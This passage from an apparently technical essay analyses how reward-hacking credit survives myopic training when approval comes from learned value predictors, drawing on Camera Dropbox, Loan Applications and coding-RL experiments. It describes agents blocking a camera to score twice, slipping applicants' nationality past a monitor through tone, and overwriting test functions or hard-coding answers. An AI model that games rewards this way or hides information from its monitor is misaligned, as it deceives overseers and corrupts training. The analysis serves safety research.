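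Errors protect the developer only if they remove more of the hacking credit than of the honest credit. If a predictor shrinks every difference between steps to a tenth of its true size, the blocking push and the honest route move closer in value but keep their order, so the break-even rate doesn't change. If the predictor instead gets the honest values right and passes on only a share k of the hacking credit, the push is valued at N + kq(X − N), and the break-even rate becomes q\*/k. With the earlier Camera Dropbox numbers, the rate rises from 0.31 to 0.62 if half the credit gets through. If less than 31% gets through, the honest route has the higher estimated value even when every completion exploits.

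We have some reason to expect these helpful errors, because the predictor has many examples of honest progress to learn from, since it appears in most episodes, but only a few of a new exploit. The protection would then be strongest early in training and weaken as the exploit became more common.

Ngo similarly considered whether manipulative plans might be more brittle than ordinary ones, so that a human supervisor's rough prediction would miss the manipulation but still capture the useful work. Ngo thought this unlikely, because engineering is generally more brittle than persuasion. To reward an agent for making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it, the supervisor has to foresee the design in detail. A supervisor who can do that can probably also foresee a manipulative plan well enough to be influenced by it. The argument is weaker for a predictor fitted to returns, which can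 learn that a type of bolt precedes success without foreseeing any design. However, such a predictor can learn in the same way that a blocked camera precedes a high return.

The few relevant experiments show that inaccurate approval reduces performance, but they don't show that it selectively removes hacking credit. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox. With more noise, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to do well, and longer horizons made the exploit more likely. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without the exploit. Their approval came from the corrected reward, so it contained no hacking credit for the noise to hide.

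The learned approval in Heath's experiment came from simple logistic classifiers that took the time step, the board and the move as inputs. None of the learned-approval runs returned to heavy exploitation, but the best one had an average return of −0.36, not much better than the −0.50 for never getting a box into the hole. Heath asks whether the absence of exploits shows that the method works or only that the approval was too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. The results don't distinguish a selective error from a general failure to learn, and most configurations had a single run. Heath also notes that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the exploit.

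### Four facts that would decide between them

The disagreement comes down to four quantities that researchers could measure.

- **The exploit rate.** If the chosen finisher rarely exploits any setup that the agent can find, a developer can safely use outcomes for tasks where the setup is otherwise worse than the honest alternative. If the agent can push the rate up, the case for a complete ban is much stronger.
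- **The predictor's capacity.** Inaccuracy is a defence only while the predictor fails to separate setup steps from honest steps that look similar but still recognizes honest progress. A larger network or better training could remove that defence without any change in the agent's behaviour.
- **The distance from setup to payoff.** Distance doesn't appear in the credit formula, so with undiscounted returns an exact predictor would give the same credit for a payoff two steps away or two hundred, if q, X and N were the same. In practice, a longer gap gives the completion more chances to go another way, and the predictor may find it harder to connect the two steps.
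- **The noise in the outcome labels.** Random errors that average to zero leave the conditional mean unchanged, so with enough episodes the hacking credit still gets through. With few episodes, they could hide it, along with the difference between a good honest step and a bad one.

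## How often completions exploit, and whose completions they are

The conditional exploit rate q depends on which setup step the agent took and on who finishes the episode. The agent chooses its own steps, but the developer can choose the finisher, which could be the agent itself, a copy saved earlier in training, a different model, or a person. Suppose for now that the finisher's behaviour stays the same while the developer collects the predictor's training data.

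### The same step with different finishers

Most evidence about finishers comes from mathematics, where developers often label a reasoning step by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and checking the answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this model the completer and defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. That potential depends on the completer, and *SCAN* (2025) points out that a predictor trained on such labels estimates only how likely the completer is to succeed from a step, which can differ a lot from whether the step is correct. Zhang goes further and treats credit measured with different finishers as different quantities, so no single finisher's figure is the true one.

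*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to label steps that people had already judged. The labels matched the human judgments 61.0% to 66.5% of the time, and a model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a maths model with 1.5 billion. Xie and colleagues describe two kinds of error. A capable completer can notice an earlier mistake, fix it and reach the right answer, which makes the mistaken step look good. A weak completer can go wrong after a correct step, which makes that step look bad. In *Athena* (2025), labels from a strong completer were 83.4% accurate and labels from a weak one 78.2%.

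None of these experiments measured exploits, but the label of a setup step, like that of a mistake that a strong model repairs, depends on what the completer does next. A step that blocks a camera could have a q close to 1 with one completer and 0 with another.

If the agent finishes its own episodes, q is its current rate of exploiting, which was at least 0.915 for the Camera Dropbox agents trained with ordinary RL. If an earlier copy finishes them, q is the agent's rate when that copy was saved. A copy saved before the agent discovered the exploit would seldom complete it in Camera Dropbox, where scoring twice takes a deliberate detour. A different model might be better or worse at both the exploit and the honest task. There is little evidence about human finishers, since Farquhar and colleagues ran no experiments with them.

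These guesses rely on the exploit needing unusual behaviour from the finisher. Some exploits need only ordinary work.

### The Loan Applications experiment

In Farquhar and colleagues' Loan Applications task, an agent reviews invented requests for a $5,000 loan. Each application lists the applicant's nationality, gender, age, income, expenses, occupation and education. In the first step of each episode, the agent reads the application and summarizes the relevant factors without recommending a decision. In the second, it reads only the summary and accepts or rejects the loan. It earns +1 if the decision matches the application's label and −1 if it doesn't.

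The designers want the agent to ignore nationality, but they built the data so that using it increases the reward. They labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore matches the label 70% of the time, and nationality always matches it. An agent that uses only cash flow earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that knows the nationality can earn 1.

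A separate model reads each summary and subtracts up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality. To exploit the task, the agent has to get the nationality past this monitor. The setup step is a summary that hints at the nationality, and the payoff step is a decision that uses the hint.

The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and the agent described the teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent wrote that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. To make a fairly good application look bad, the agent sometimes dwelt on missing information, such as the applicant's credit history. The monitor barely penalized the agent, with average penalties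 below 0.002.

Farquhar and colleagues checked whether nationality caused the decisions by swapping the nationality on each application, keeping everything else the same, including the label, and running the agent again. An agent that ignores nationality should earn the same reward as before. The agent trained with ordinary RL earned much less after the swap, while the myopic agent, whose approval for the summary came from the monitor, still earned about 0.4. Each method had five runs.

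The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hidden hints. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hinted through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### A frozen model completes the exploit

Farquhar and colleagues then changed where the myopic agent's approval came from. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model finished the episode by making the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training never updated the frozen model, so it never learned to look for hints about nationality.

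The agent quickly learned the exploit anyway. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The swap test showed that nationality now affected the agent's own decisions too. The myopic agent still earns a reward for its own decision in the second step, so it can learn to use hints once the summaries contain them. It learned both halves of the exploit without any reward passing from its second step back to its first.

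The credit formula helps explain why this was so easy. Suppose the finisher follows the tone of a slanted summary in a share q of cases and otherwise goes by cash flow. The average reward is 0.4 + 0.6q for a slanted summary and 0.4 for a neutral one. When the finisher ignores the slant, the two summaries earn the same, so N equals A and the break-even rate is zero. Even if the finisher followed the tone only one time in ten, the slanted summary would be worth 0.46 and the agent would prefer it.

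The experiment shows that a frozen finisher can complete an exploit, but not how often it will. It used one artificial two-step task in which nationality perfectly predicted the label. Farquhar and colleagues also measured the effect through reward and did not count how many of the frozen model's decisions followed the tone, so q is unknown.

Their follow-up experiment shows which exploits freezing does discourage. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and measured the percentage by which its reward fell short of the agent's. For the myopic agent approved by the monitor, the gap was about 50%. That agent earned about 0.4, so the frozen model must have earned about 0.2 and got roughly 60% of decisions right. For ordinary RL, the gap was small at first and grew to a similar size. The early slanted summaries therefore worked almost as well for the frozen model as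 for the agent. The later ones worked better for the agent than for the frozen model, because the agent had learned to interpret its own hints.

A frozen finisher would give less approval to those later summaries. Freezing the finisher removes the reward for a private code between the agent's two steps, but it still rewards hints that any reader would follow, and human readers might follow them too. A loan officer who would never knowingly use nationality could still reject an applicant after reading a gloomy summary, because nothing in the summary shows why it is gloomy.

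*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a similar failure. A model generated research ideas, and a judge model compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit an empty template with placeholders for the reasoning and answer. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward was near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and close to 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading samples that had earned full marks. Myopic training would not have helped, because the exploit took only one step.

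### Training searches for setups that work on the finisher

A finisher has a different q for every setup step, and the agent's training favours the steps where q is high.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a summary. The frozen model follows the tone half the time with ten of them and never with the other 990. A developer who tested the frozen model on random wordings would measure an average q of 0.005 and might conclude that it was safe. But the agent earns an average of 0.40 for each of the 990 wordings and 0.70 for each of the ten, so training makes the ten more likely. Eventually the agent uses only those ten, and q in its episodes is 0.5 even though the frozen model has not changed.

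The number that matters is therefore the highest hacking credit among the setups the agent can find, which depends on the payoff as well as q. Random testing mostly measures setups the agent will stop using. A better test would train an agent against the proposed finisher in a sandbox and then measure q on the steps the agent learned. This would give only a lower bound, since a stronger agent or one trained for longer might find better setups.

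### Step values from a reference policy

A developer can separate the finisher from the agent deliberately by measuring the value of each step under a reference policy. Setlur and colleagues do this with process advantage verifiers, which are predictors trained on completions by a separate model that they call the prover. A step's score is the change it makes to the prover's chance of success. During training, the agent's effective reward for action a in state s is

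Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π is the expected outcome if the agent finishes, A^μ is the score from the prover, and α is a weight.

Setlur and colleagues wanted to improve maths performance, not to prevent exploits. They scored steps with completions from a separate prover because using the agent's own completions gives the same policy-gradient update as the final outcome alone. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. When they used the value of each step under strong provers as a reward, the agent learned only to rephrase the question. The best prover in their RL experiments was a 2-billion-parameter model, even when the agent had 9 billion parameters. Training with the resulting scores improved accuracy by more than 7% over training with outcomes alone.

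If the reference policy never exploits a setup, the setup step gets no credit from hacking, no matter how often the agent itself exploits it. This is the most favorable case for using outcomes in approval, but several things can make it fail to hold.

The formula Setlur and colleagues use for training still includes the agent's own expected outcome, Q^π. Let q_π be the agent's exploit rate, and suppose the agent and the reference policy have the same N and A. The agent's outcomes then favour the setup by (q_π − q\*)(X − N), where q\* is the break-even rate, while the reference scores count against it by α(A − N), which equals αq\*(X − N). The setup still has the higher total unless

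α ≥ q_π/q\* − 1

With q_π at 0.915 and q\* at 0.31, α would have to be about 2 just to make the two routes equal. Myopic training avoids this problem by leaving out Q^π and using only the immediate reward and the reference scores.

Removing hacking credit isn't enough to discourage a setup that looks better than the honest alternative even without an exploit, as weak tests probably do in the coding experiment. The reference policy may also complete an exploit without any tendency to cheat, as the frozen loan model did.

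Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with a best-of-K policy as the prover, but such a policy can exploit more often than the agent does. It samples K completions and keeps the one that scores highest. If the agent succeeds with probability Q, the best-of-K policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. They found that K = 4 worked best for search with most of their models. But if the training reward decides which completion is best, the policy also keeps an exploit whenever one of the K completions contains one. Suppose each completion has a 10% chance of exploiting a blocked camera, well below the break-even rate of 31%. The best of four then exploits it 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, so the blocking push is worth 0.95 and beats the honest route.

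The reference policy therefore has to be good enough at the honest task to distinguish useful steps from useless ones, while almost never completing an exploit. *RLAD* (2025) illustrates how hard it can be to learn from another model's success. It rewards one model for writing hints that help a second model solve maths problems. The reward gives no useful signal if the second model is too weak or too strong, and the first model can also earn a high reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the hint.

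Using a separate reference policy also takes more computation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, added a small prover with 1.5 billion parameters to a labelling process that already sampled eight completions from a larger model. Labelling then took 17% more time and generated 2.4 times as much text. That seems a modest increase if the prover does avoid the exploit.

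### Averaging completions or asking whether any succeeded

The same completions can give a step different labels, depending on how the developer combines their results. Wang and colleagues describe two rules for problems with a right answer. Soft estimation labels the step with the share of completions that reach the answer, while hard estimation labels it 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the soft label is the mean of K results and the hard label is their maximum.

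Suppose only an exploit can succeed after a certain setup step, and each completion exploits it with probability q. The soft label then averages q over many sets of completions, although any one set gives a noisy estimate, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes. The hard label is 0 only if all K completions fail, so its average is

1 − (1 − q)^K

If q is 0.05 and K is 8, the probability that at least one completion exploits is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. A predictor trained on hard labels with squared error or cross-entropy would learn to output 0.34, nearly seven times the actual exploit rate. With 32 completions it would output 0.81. Sampling more completions increases the chance that a rare exploit makes the hard label positive, whereas it makes a soft label more precise.

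Eight completions with hard labels is a realistic choice. Wang and colleagues used it for their main results, largely because two-valued labels fit the usual way of training language models, and Xie and colleagues also used it. Hard labels may also perform better, because an imperfect completer often fails after a correct step, which lowers the soft label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found little difference between hard and soft labels on unfiltered data, but hard labels worked substantially better once noisy labels were filtered out.

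False positives also occur in ordinary maths. Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 hand-judged steps. Accuracy reached 86% with four completions, then fell as they sampled more. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with at least one successful completion were wrong. A rare exploit would produce a false positive in the same way as a lucky recovery from a mistake.

If each step has one fixed chance of success, the step with the higher chance also has the higher average hard label. But a predictor often has to average over problems it can't distinguish, and hard labels can then favor the setup step even when the honest step succeeds more often. Suppose the honest step always leads to success on 30% of problems and never on the rest, while the setup step leads to a successful exploit 5% of the time on every problem. Soft labels average 0.30 for the honest step and 0.05 for the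 setup step. Hard labels with K = 8 average 0.30 and 0.34.

The order can also change when returns vary in size, as in Camera Dropbox. If the developer labels a step with the highest return among eight completions, the setup matches the value of the honest route when 1 − (1 − q)⁸ = 0.31. This lowers the break-even value of q from 0.31 to 0.045.

Xie and colleagues reduce false positives by having a second model check whether each successful completion succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. If it did, the completion counts as a failure for that step. With one of the completers, this raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. A developer could filter exploits in a similar way. If q were 0.8 and a judge removed nine out of ten exploiting completions, the rate among the remaining completions would be 0.08/0.28, or 0.29, just below the break-even rate for soft labels. But this only works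 for exploits the judge can recognize, and myopic training is mainly used to prevent exploits that nobody can recognize.

### When one exploit in the data is enough

Q-learning, a standard RL method, takes a maximum in a different place. It keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each recorded step, it moves the estimate for that action towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. It therefore estimates what would follow if the agent chose the action with the highest estimate at every later step, not what usually followed in the data. Farquhar and colleagues take the same maximum in the value iteration they use for their main Camera Dropbox results, but they calculate it from the rules of the game instead of from recorded episodes.

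Suppose 1,000 recorded episodes contain a blocked camera and only one of them goes on to score twice. The average return is about 0.50, because q is 0.001. Q-learning can replay that one episode's steps until the reward for the second box has passed back to the blocking push, whose estimated value is then 1.80. This depends on coverage, meaning whether the data contain the steps that lead from the setup to the payoff. Once they do, further examples don't raise the value that Q-learning is heading towards, although they may help a neural network learn it.

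Those steps don't all have to come from one episode. Suppose one agent blocks the camera with a push and then wanders off, while another reaches the same board by a different route and scores twice. Q-learning can give the first agent's push full credit for the second agent's payoff, even if no agent that made that push ever exploited the blocked camera.

For a q of 0.05, the three ways of combining completions give very different values for blocking the camera:

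| Rule for estimating value | Value of blocking the camera | Compared with the honest route (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all completions | 0.57 | 0.33 lower |
| Best of eight completions | 0.94 | 0.04 higher |
| Q-learning, with the whole exploit in the data | 1.80 | 0.90 higher |

Q-learning does not always give the highest estimate of the three, because it takes the maximum over the agent's choices but averages over chance. If an exploit works only when a random inspection misses it, which happens 5% of the time, Q-learning with enough data estimates a success rate of 0.05. The hard label with eight completions averages 0.34, because it is 1 if any of the eight succeeds.

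The rule also determines how much a developer gains by removing exploits from the training data. If the predictor learns an average, cutting q from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the hacking credit from 0.13 to 0.0013. With Q-learning, the same cut may not reduce the credit at all, because a single remaining example can produce the full credit.

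## How exploit rates change while the agent trains

The calculations so far have used a fixed value of q, but q changes as the agent trains. Myopic training still directly rewards the push that sends the second box into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't prevent single-step exploits, and once the camera is blocked, this push is a single-step exploit. Whenever the agent stands behind the second box with the camera blocked, training makes it more likely to push, so q rises.

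Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent could find a setup by accident, if the setup also scores well over a short horizon, and then exploit it. They consider this much less dangerous than optimizing for exploits directly, because a myopic agent is unlikely to find a complicated exploit by accident. In Camera Dropbox, the accident is easy because one honest route pushes a box in front of the camera. A value predictor also makes such accidents matter more, because it trains on their payoffs.

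### The refitting loop

Suppose the developer regularly refits the predictor to the agent's latest episodes. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes. It blocks the camera in some of them, and in a share q of those it goes on to score twice.
2. The developer fits the predictor to the returns, so the estimated value of blocking the camera becomes N + q(X − N).
3. The agent trains myopically, with the predictor's estimates as approval. The reward for the second box raises q, while the approval changes how often the agent blocks the camera.
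4. The next batch contains a higher q, so the next refit gives the blocking push a higher value.

While q is below the break-even rate, approval steers the agent away from the camera even as q rises. Above that rate, a rise in either approval or q raises the other.

Developers already run loops like this to improve performance. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each of three rounds, Choudhury collected 10,000 episodes from the current agent, averaged the returns that followed each action, fitted a predictor to those averages, and trained the agent to choose actions with high estimates. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. The agent learned each action only from the predictor's estimate for that action, as a myopic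 agent would if the estimate were its approval.

Choudhury's method is a form of policy iteration, a standard RL algorithm that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. With exact estimates, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last, which is why the myopic agent in Farquhar and colleagues' theorem does at least as well as the expert whose value function it uses. Enough rounds produce the best policy for the reward in use, and in Camera Dropbox that policy blocks the camera. Myopic training with a regularly refitted predictor can therefore learn the same policy as ordinary RL, even though each round optimizes only one step ahead.

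### A simulation with the Camera Dropbox values

A small simulation shows how quickly this can happen. It uses the values from the earlier example: 0.90 for the honest route (A), 1.80 for blocking the camera and exploiting (X), and 0.50 for blocking it without exploiting (N). The break-even rate is 0.31, and p is the share of episodes in which the agent blocks the camera.

The update rule comes from Choudhury, whose agent maximizes the predictor's estimate minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the previous round's policy. For a choice between two options, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in estimated value. With β = 1, each round makes two changes:

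- It multiplies the odds of blocking the camera, p/(1 − p), by exp(V − A), where V = N + q(X − N) is the refitted estimate.
- It multiplies the odds of exploiting a blocked camera, q/(1 − q), by exp(p(X − N)).

The extra p in the second rule is an assumption. It slows learning about the payoff when few episodes reach a blocked camera. The simulation treats everything after the blocking push as one choice that gives its full reward at once, whereas a real agent would have to learn a dozen or more moves. The simulation also assumes an exact predictor and keeps A, X and N fixed.

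Both runs in the table start with the agent blocking the camera in half of its episodes:

| Refits | Start below break-even: blocks camera | Start below break-even: q | Start above break-even: blocks camera | Start above break-even: q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.27 | 61% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.38 | 73% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.94 |
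| 6 | 57% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.94 | 99% | 1.00 |

Starting below the break-even rate only delays the exploit. For three rounds the agent blocks the camera less often each round, and a developer who tracked only the blocking push would think training was working. But the camera is still blocked often enough for the agent to learn what to do once it is blocked. By the third refit, q has passed 0.31, and the predictor favours the push from then on. The overall exploit rate gives an earlier warning, because it rises from 5% to 15% during those three rounds.

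Training doesn't always lead to the exploit. If the agent starts with q at 0.10 but blocks the camera in only 5% of episodes, it abandons the setup before it learns the payoff. After eight refits, it blocks the camera in 0.7% of episodes, and q has risen only to 0.13. The tipping point is blocking the camera in roughly 15% of episodes at the start. Below the break-even rate, the outcome depends on whether the agent gives up the setup faster than it learns to exploit it. An honest route that often passes in front of the camera makes this worse.

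*Performative Prediction* (2020) describes such loops in general, where models influence their own future training data. It calls a model stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining no longer changes it. Repeated retraining can reach a stable model if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. The simulation has two kinds of stable outcome, one where the agent ignores the camera and another where it always blocks the camera and scores twice. The predictor is accurate in both, so its accuracy on the agent's latest episodes wouldn't show the developer which one training had reached.

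### Keeping the old predictor

A developer could break the loop by fitting the predictor once and never updating it. In the run that started at q = 0.10, the blocking push would keep its original value of 0.63, and after eight rounds the agent would block the camera in 10% of episodes instead of 83%. But the reward for the second box would still train the payoff step, and q would reach 0.71. If the developer then refitted the predictor even once, the push's value would jump to 1.42, well above that of the honest route.

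Freezing also preserves a bad starting point. In the run that started at q = 0.40, the old estimate of 1.02 already favours blocking the camera, so after eight rounds the agent blocks it in 72% of episodes, and that rate is still drifting upwards.

When Choudhury kept training the agent against the same predictor, its success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the predictor's scores continued to rise. The agent had moved away from the episodes the predictor was trained on and was exploiting the predictor's mistakes. An ensemble of predictors trained on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose too. Retraining the predictor on new episodes reduced the problem.

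Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, had more success with a frozen predictor. They trained one on about 560,000 maths solutions with known outcomes, then used its estimate of success as the only reward for further RL. The predictor gave longer solutions lower scores than shorter ones to the same problem with the same outcome, and a model trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues corrected for length and converted the score to a pass or fail, so that raising it further above the threshold brought no extra reward. The model trained with these changes matched one trained on real outcome labels over 300 training steps.

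Refitting, the usual remedy when an agent exploits its predictor, helps in these cases because new outcomes correct the predictor's mistakes about the training reward. But blocking the camera exploits the reward itself. It does earn a high training reward, so new outcomes confirm its value and refitting strengthens the exploit.

We lack experiments on this loop that include a setup step. Heath's runs with learned approval in Camera Dropbox were too short to show whether the exploit would return. There is much better evidence on how quickly exploits spread once the model has a chance to use them.

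### 325 coding runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems, covering 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, or individual attempts at a problem. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each attempt earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check with a deliberate loophole:

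- **Overwrite.** The prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't show it. The model can write its own version, and the weaker check runs that version.
- **Lazy.** The weaker check uses only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model can write code that returns those answers and nothing else.

Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model hacked in at least half of its rollouts. One model that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset than a model that had hacked less, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset.

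The training recipe also affected when hacking began, even with the same starting model. Hacking could begin earlier with more rollouts per problem, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and earn reward. If a model hacks in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. The learning rate and the order of the problems also changed the onset. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

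They then built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or some other result for each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model on eight unseen recipes. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. They also used the simulator to help design and choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

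These runs measure how often a model exploits, not the value of a setup step. The model produces each solution in one attempt, and no value predictor scores an earlier action. The hack label also covers more than exploits that earned undeserved reward. In the Overwrite runs, it includes correct solutions with a rigged test function. The closest equivalent in Camera Dropbox would be a game where the camera is blocked from the start. The overall exploit rate and q would then be equal, and the onset would show how long q takes to reach one half.

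The Camera Dropbox simulation may underestimate the chance that an agent learns an exploit with a rare setup. In the simulator, Deng and colleagues let a rewarded hack on one problem raise the chance of hacking on others. The problems with the strongest estimated effect had solutions with hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. If exploits of setup steps spread in the same way, q could rise for a setup the agent hardly ever visits, because the agent has practised the payoff elsewhere. The agent that blocked the camera in only 5% of episodes might then learn the exploit.

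### What the starting rate can predict

In an earlier experiment, words that were more common before training took fewer steps to reach half of the model's stories. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post that Deng and colleagues cite, describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped after 100 steps.

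Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saved three to five steps. The update rule in the Camera Dropbox simulation gives a similar pattern when the camera is always blocked, because each round multiplies the odds of exploiting by the same amount, so each halving of a low starting rate adds a fixed delay. Rarer words took much longer than this pattern predicts. According to Prime Intellect, the model spends most of that time just finding the word. At a rate of 0.16%, only about one in five batches of 128 stories would contain "Tuesday", and the others would give training nothing to reinforce.

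The two findings are compatible, because Prime Intellect changed the word but kept the model, task and training settings the same, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and training recipes. Prime Intellect also found that, with the same hidden word, the task affected how quickly the exploit spread. "Silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the model had to pass every check in a difficult writing task, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit on seven checks and could gradually improve. A low starting rate therefore delays the exploit, but the length of the delay depends on whether the model can still earn more reward by doing the task as intended.

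Farquhar and colleagues' coding task shows how a low starting exploit rate can make a training method look safer than it is. In early versions of the task, the model had so little tendency to hack that ordinary RL and myopic training both produced safe behaviour. A developer who tested only those versions could have concluded that ordinary RL was safe, but the model trained with it later learned to write trivial tests.

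The agent's starting tendency matters less when approval doesn't depend on its episodes. The Camera Dropbox agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training lost the habit under myopic training because its approval came from the corrected reward. A predictor fitted to that agent's episodes would have valued the blocking push at nearly 1.80, twice as much as the honest route, and the habit would have persisted.

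### From an easy exploit to a coordinated one

An agent can also switch to a different kind of exploit during training. In the Loan Applications task, Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the same summaries as the agent and measured the percentage by which the frozen model's reward fell short of the agent's. Under ordinary RL, this gap, which they call the learned decision advantage, grew from a low level to about 50%. They conclude from this growth that the agent began with an exploit that needed no coordination between its two steps and later found a better one that did.

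The measurement reflects more than coordination. The myopic agent wrote neutral summaries and didn't use nationality, but it also had an advantage of about 50%, because it had learned to make better decisions from those summaries than the frozen model did. Some of the increase under ordinary RL could have the same cause. The frozen model's early success with the slanted summaries is still good evidence that the first exploit was easy to complete.

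The main obstacle in the refitting loop is that the agent may abandon the setup before it learns the payoff. An easy exploit could remove that obstacle. If a slanted summary already earns more with an untrained decision-maker, the predictor assigns it a higher value from the first fit. The agent then writes slanted summaries often, and the practice it gets at reading them raises q further. A developer who measured q only at the start would capture the easy exploit but miss the increase that comes from learning to coordinate.

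## What the predictor can tell apart

The simulation assumed an exact predictor, one that gives the correct mean return after every distinct step. But a real predictor may give the setup step and some harmless steps the same estimate because they look alike, or it may store the returns of individual episodes instead of averaging over them.

### Steps that look alike

Suppose a predictor for Camera Dropbox receives only each box's distance from the hole. A box two cells to the right of the hole then produces the same input as a box two cells above it, although only the first blocks the camera. This is called aliasing. The predictor has to give the same estimate to every situation that shares an input. With squared error, that estimate is the mean return across those situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

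When q is 0.8, the push that blocks the camera is worth 1.54. If it makes up 10% of a group of steps that the predictor can't tell apart, and the others are worth 0.90, the predictor estimates every step in the group at 0.1 × 1.54 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.96. The blocking push's estimated lead over the honest route shrinks from 0.64 to 0.06, and the estimate for each harmless step rises by 0.06. The total extra credit is the same, but it is spread over ten times as many steps.

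Whether this helps depends on the choice the agent faces. If it is choosing between the blocking push and a look-alike, approval gives it no reason to prefer either. If the honest alternative is outside the group and worth 0.90, the agent still learns to prefer blocking the camera, but more slowly. Under the simulation's update rule, a gap of 0.64 multiplies the odds of blocking the camera by 1.90 per round, while a gap of 0.06 multiplies them by about 1.07.

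The value of the look-alikes also matters. The table keeps the blocking push at 10% of the group and compares the group's estimate with an honest route worth 0.90:

| Value of the look-alikes | Group's estimate if q = 0.8 | Group's estimate if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Look-alikes with low rewards can cancel the exploit's advantage. In the first row, the honest route has the higher estimate even though four in five completions exploit. In the last row, the look-alikes have high rewards, so the group has a higher estimate than the honest route even if no completion exploits. The agent therefore learns to block the camera. It then gets plenty of practice with the camera blocked, so q starts to rise.

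For language agents, aliasing often comes from the input, so a larger network can't fix it. The predictor usually receives the text of the episode so far, which may leave out something important, such as the contents of a file the agent changed. In Zhang's survey, two researchers examined 42 methods for assigning credit and found that only 10 had a way to handle histories that omit something relevant to the outcome. Zhang recommends that developers either justify the assumption that the history is complete or check it against the environment's full state.

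### Memorized returns

A large network can have the opposite problem. In a long episode, almost every sequence of steps is unique, so it appears in the training data with only one return. A network with enough parameters can store each of these returns and reach zero training error without averaging any of them.

In the earlier example, the camera was blocked in 125 episodes, and the exploit followed in 100 of them. An ideal predictor gives all 125 blocking pushes a value of 1.54. A predictor that has memorized the episodes gives 1.80 to the 100 pushes that led to the exploit and 0.50 to the other 25.

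The predictor's estimate for a new step depends on which stored episodes that step resembles. If the network in effect matches each new blocking push to one of the 125 at random, it will output 1.80 four times in five and 0.50 otherwise. Individual scores are very noisy, but they average 1.54, and an agent trained on thousands of them will learn from the average. If the network instead recognizes only the starting position, every move in an episode gets about the same estimate, which removes the credit for both hacking and honest progress.

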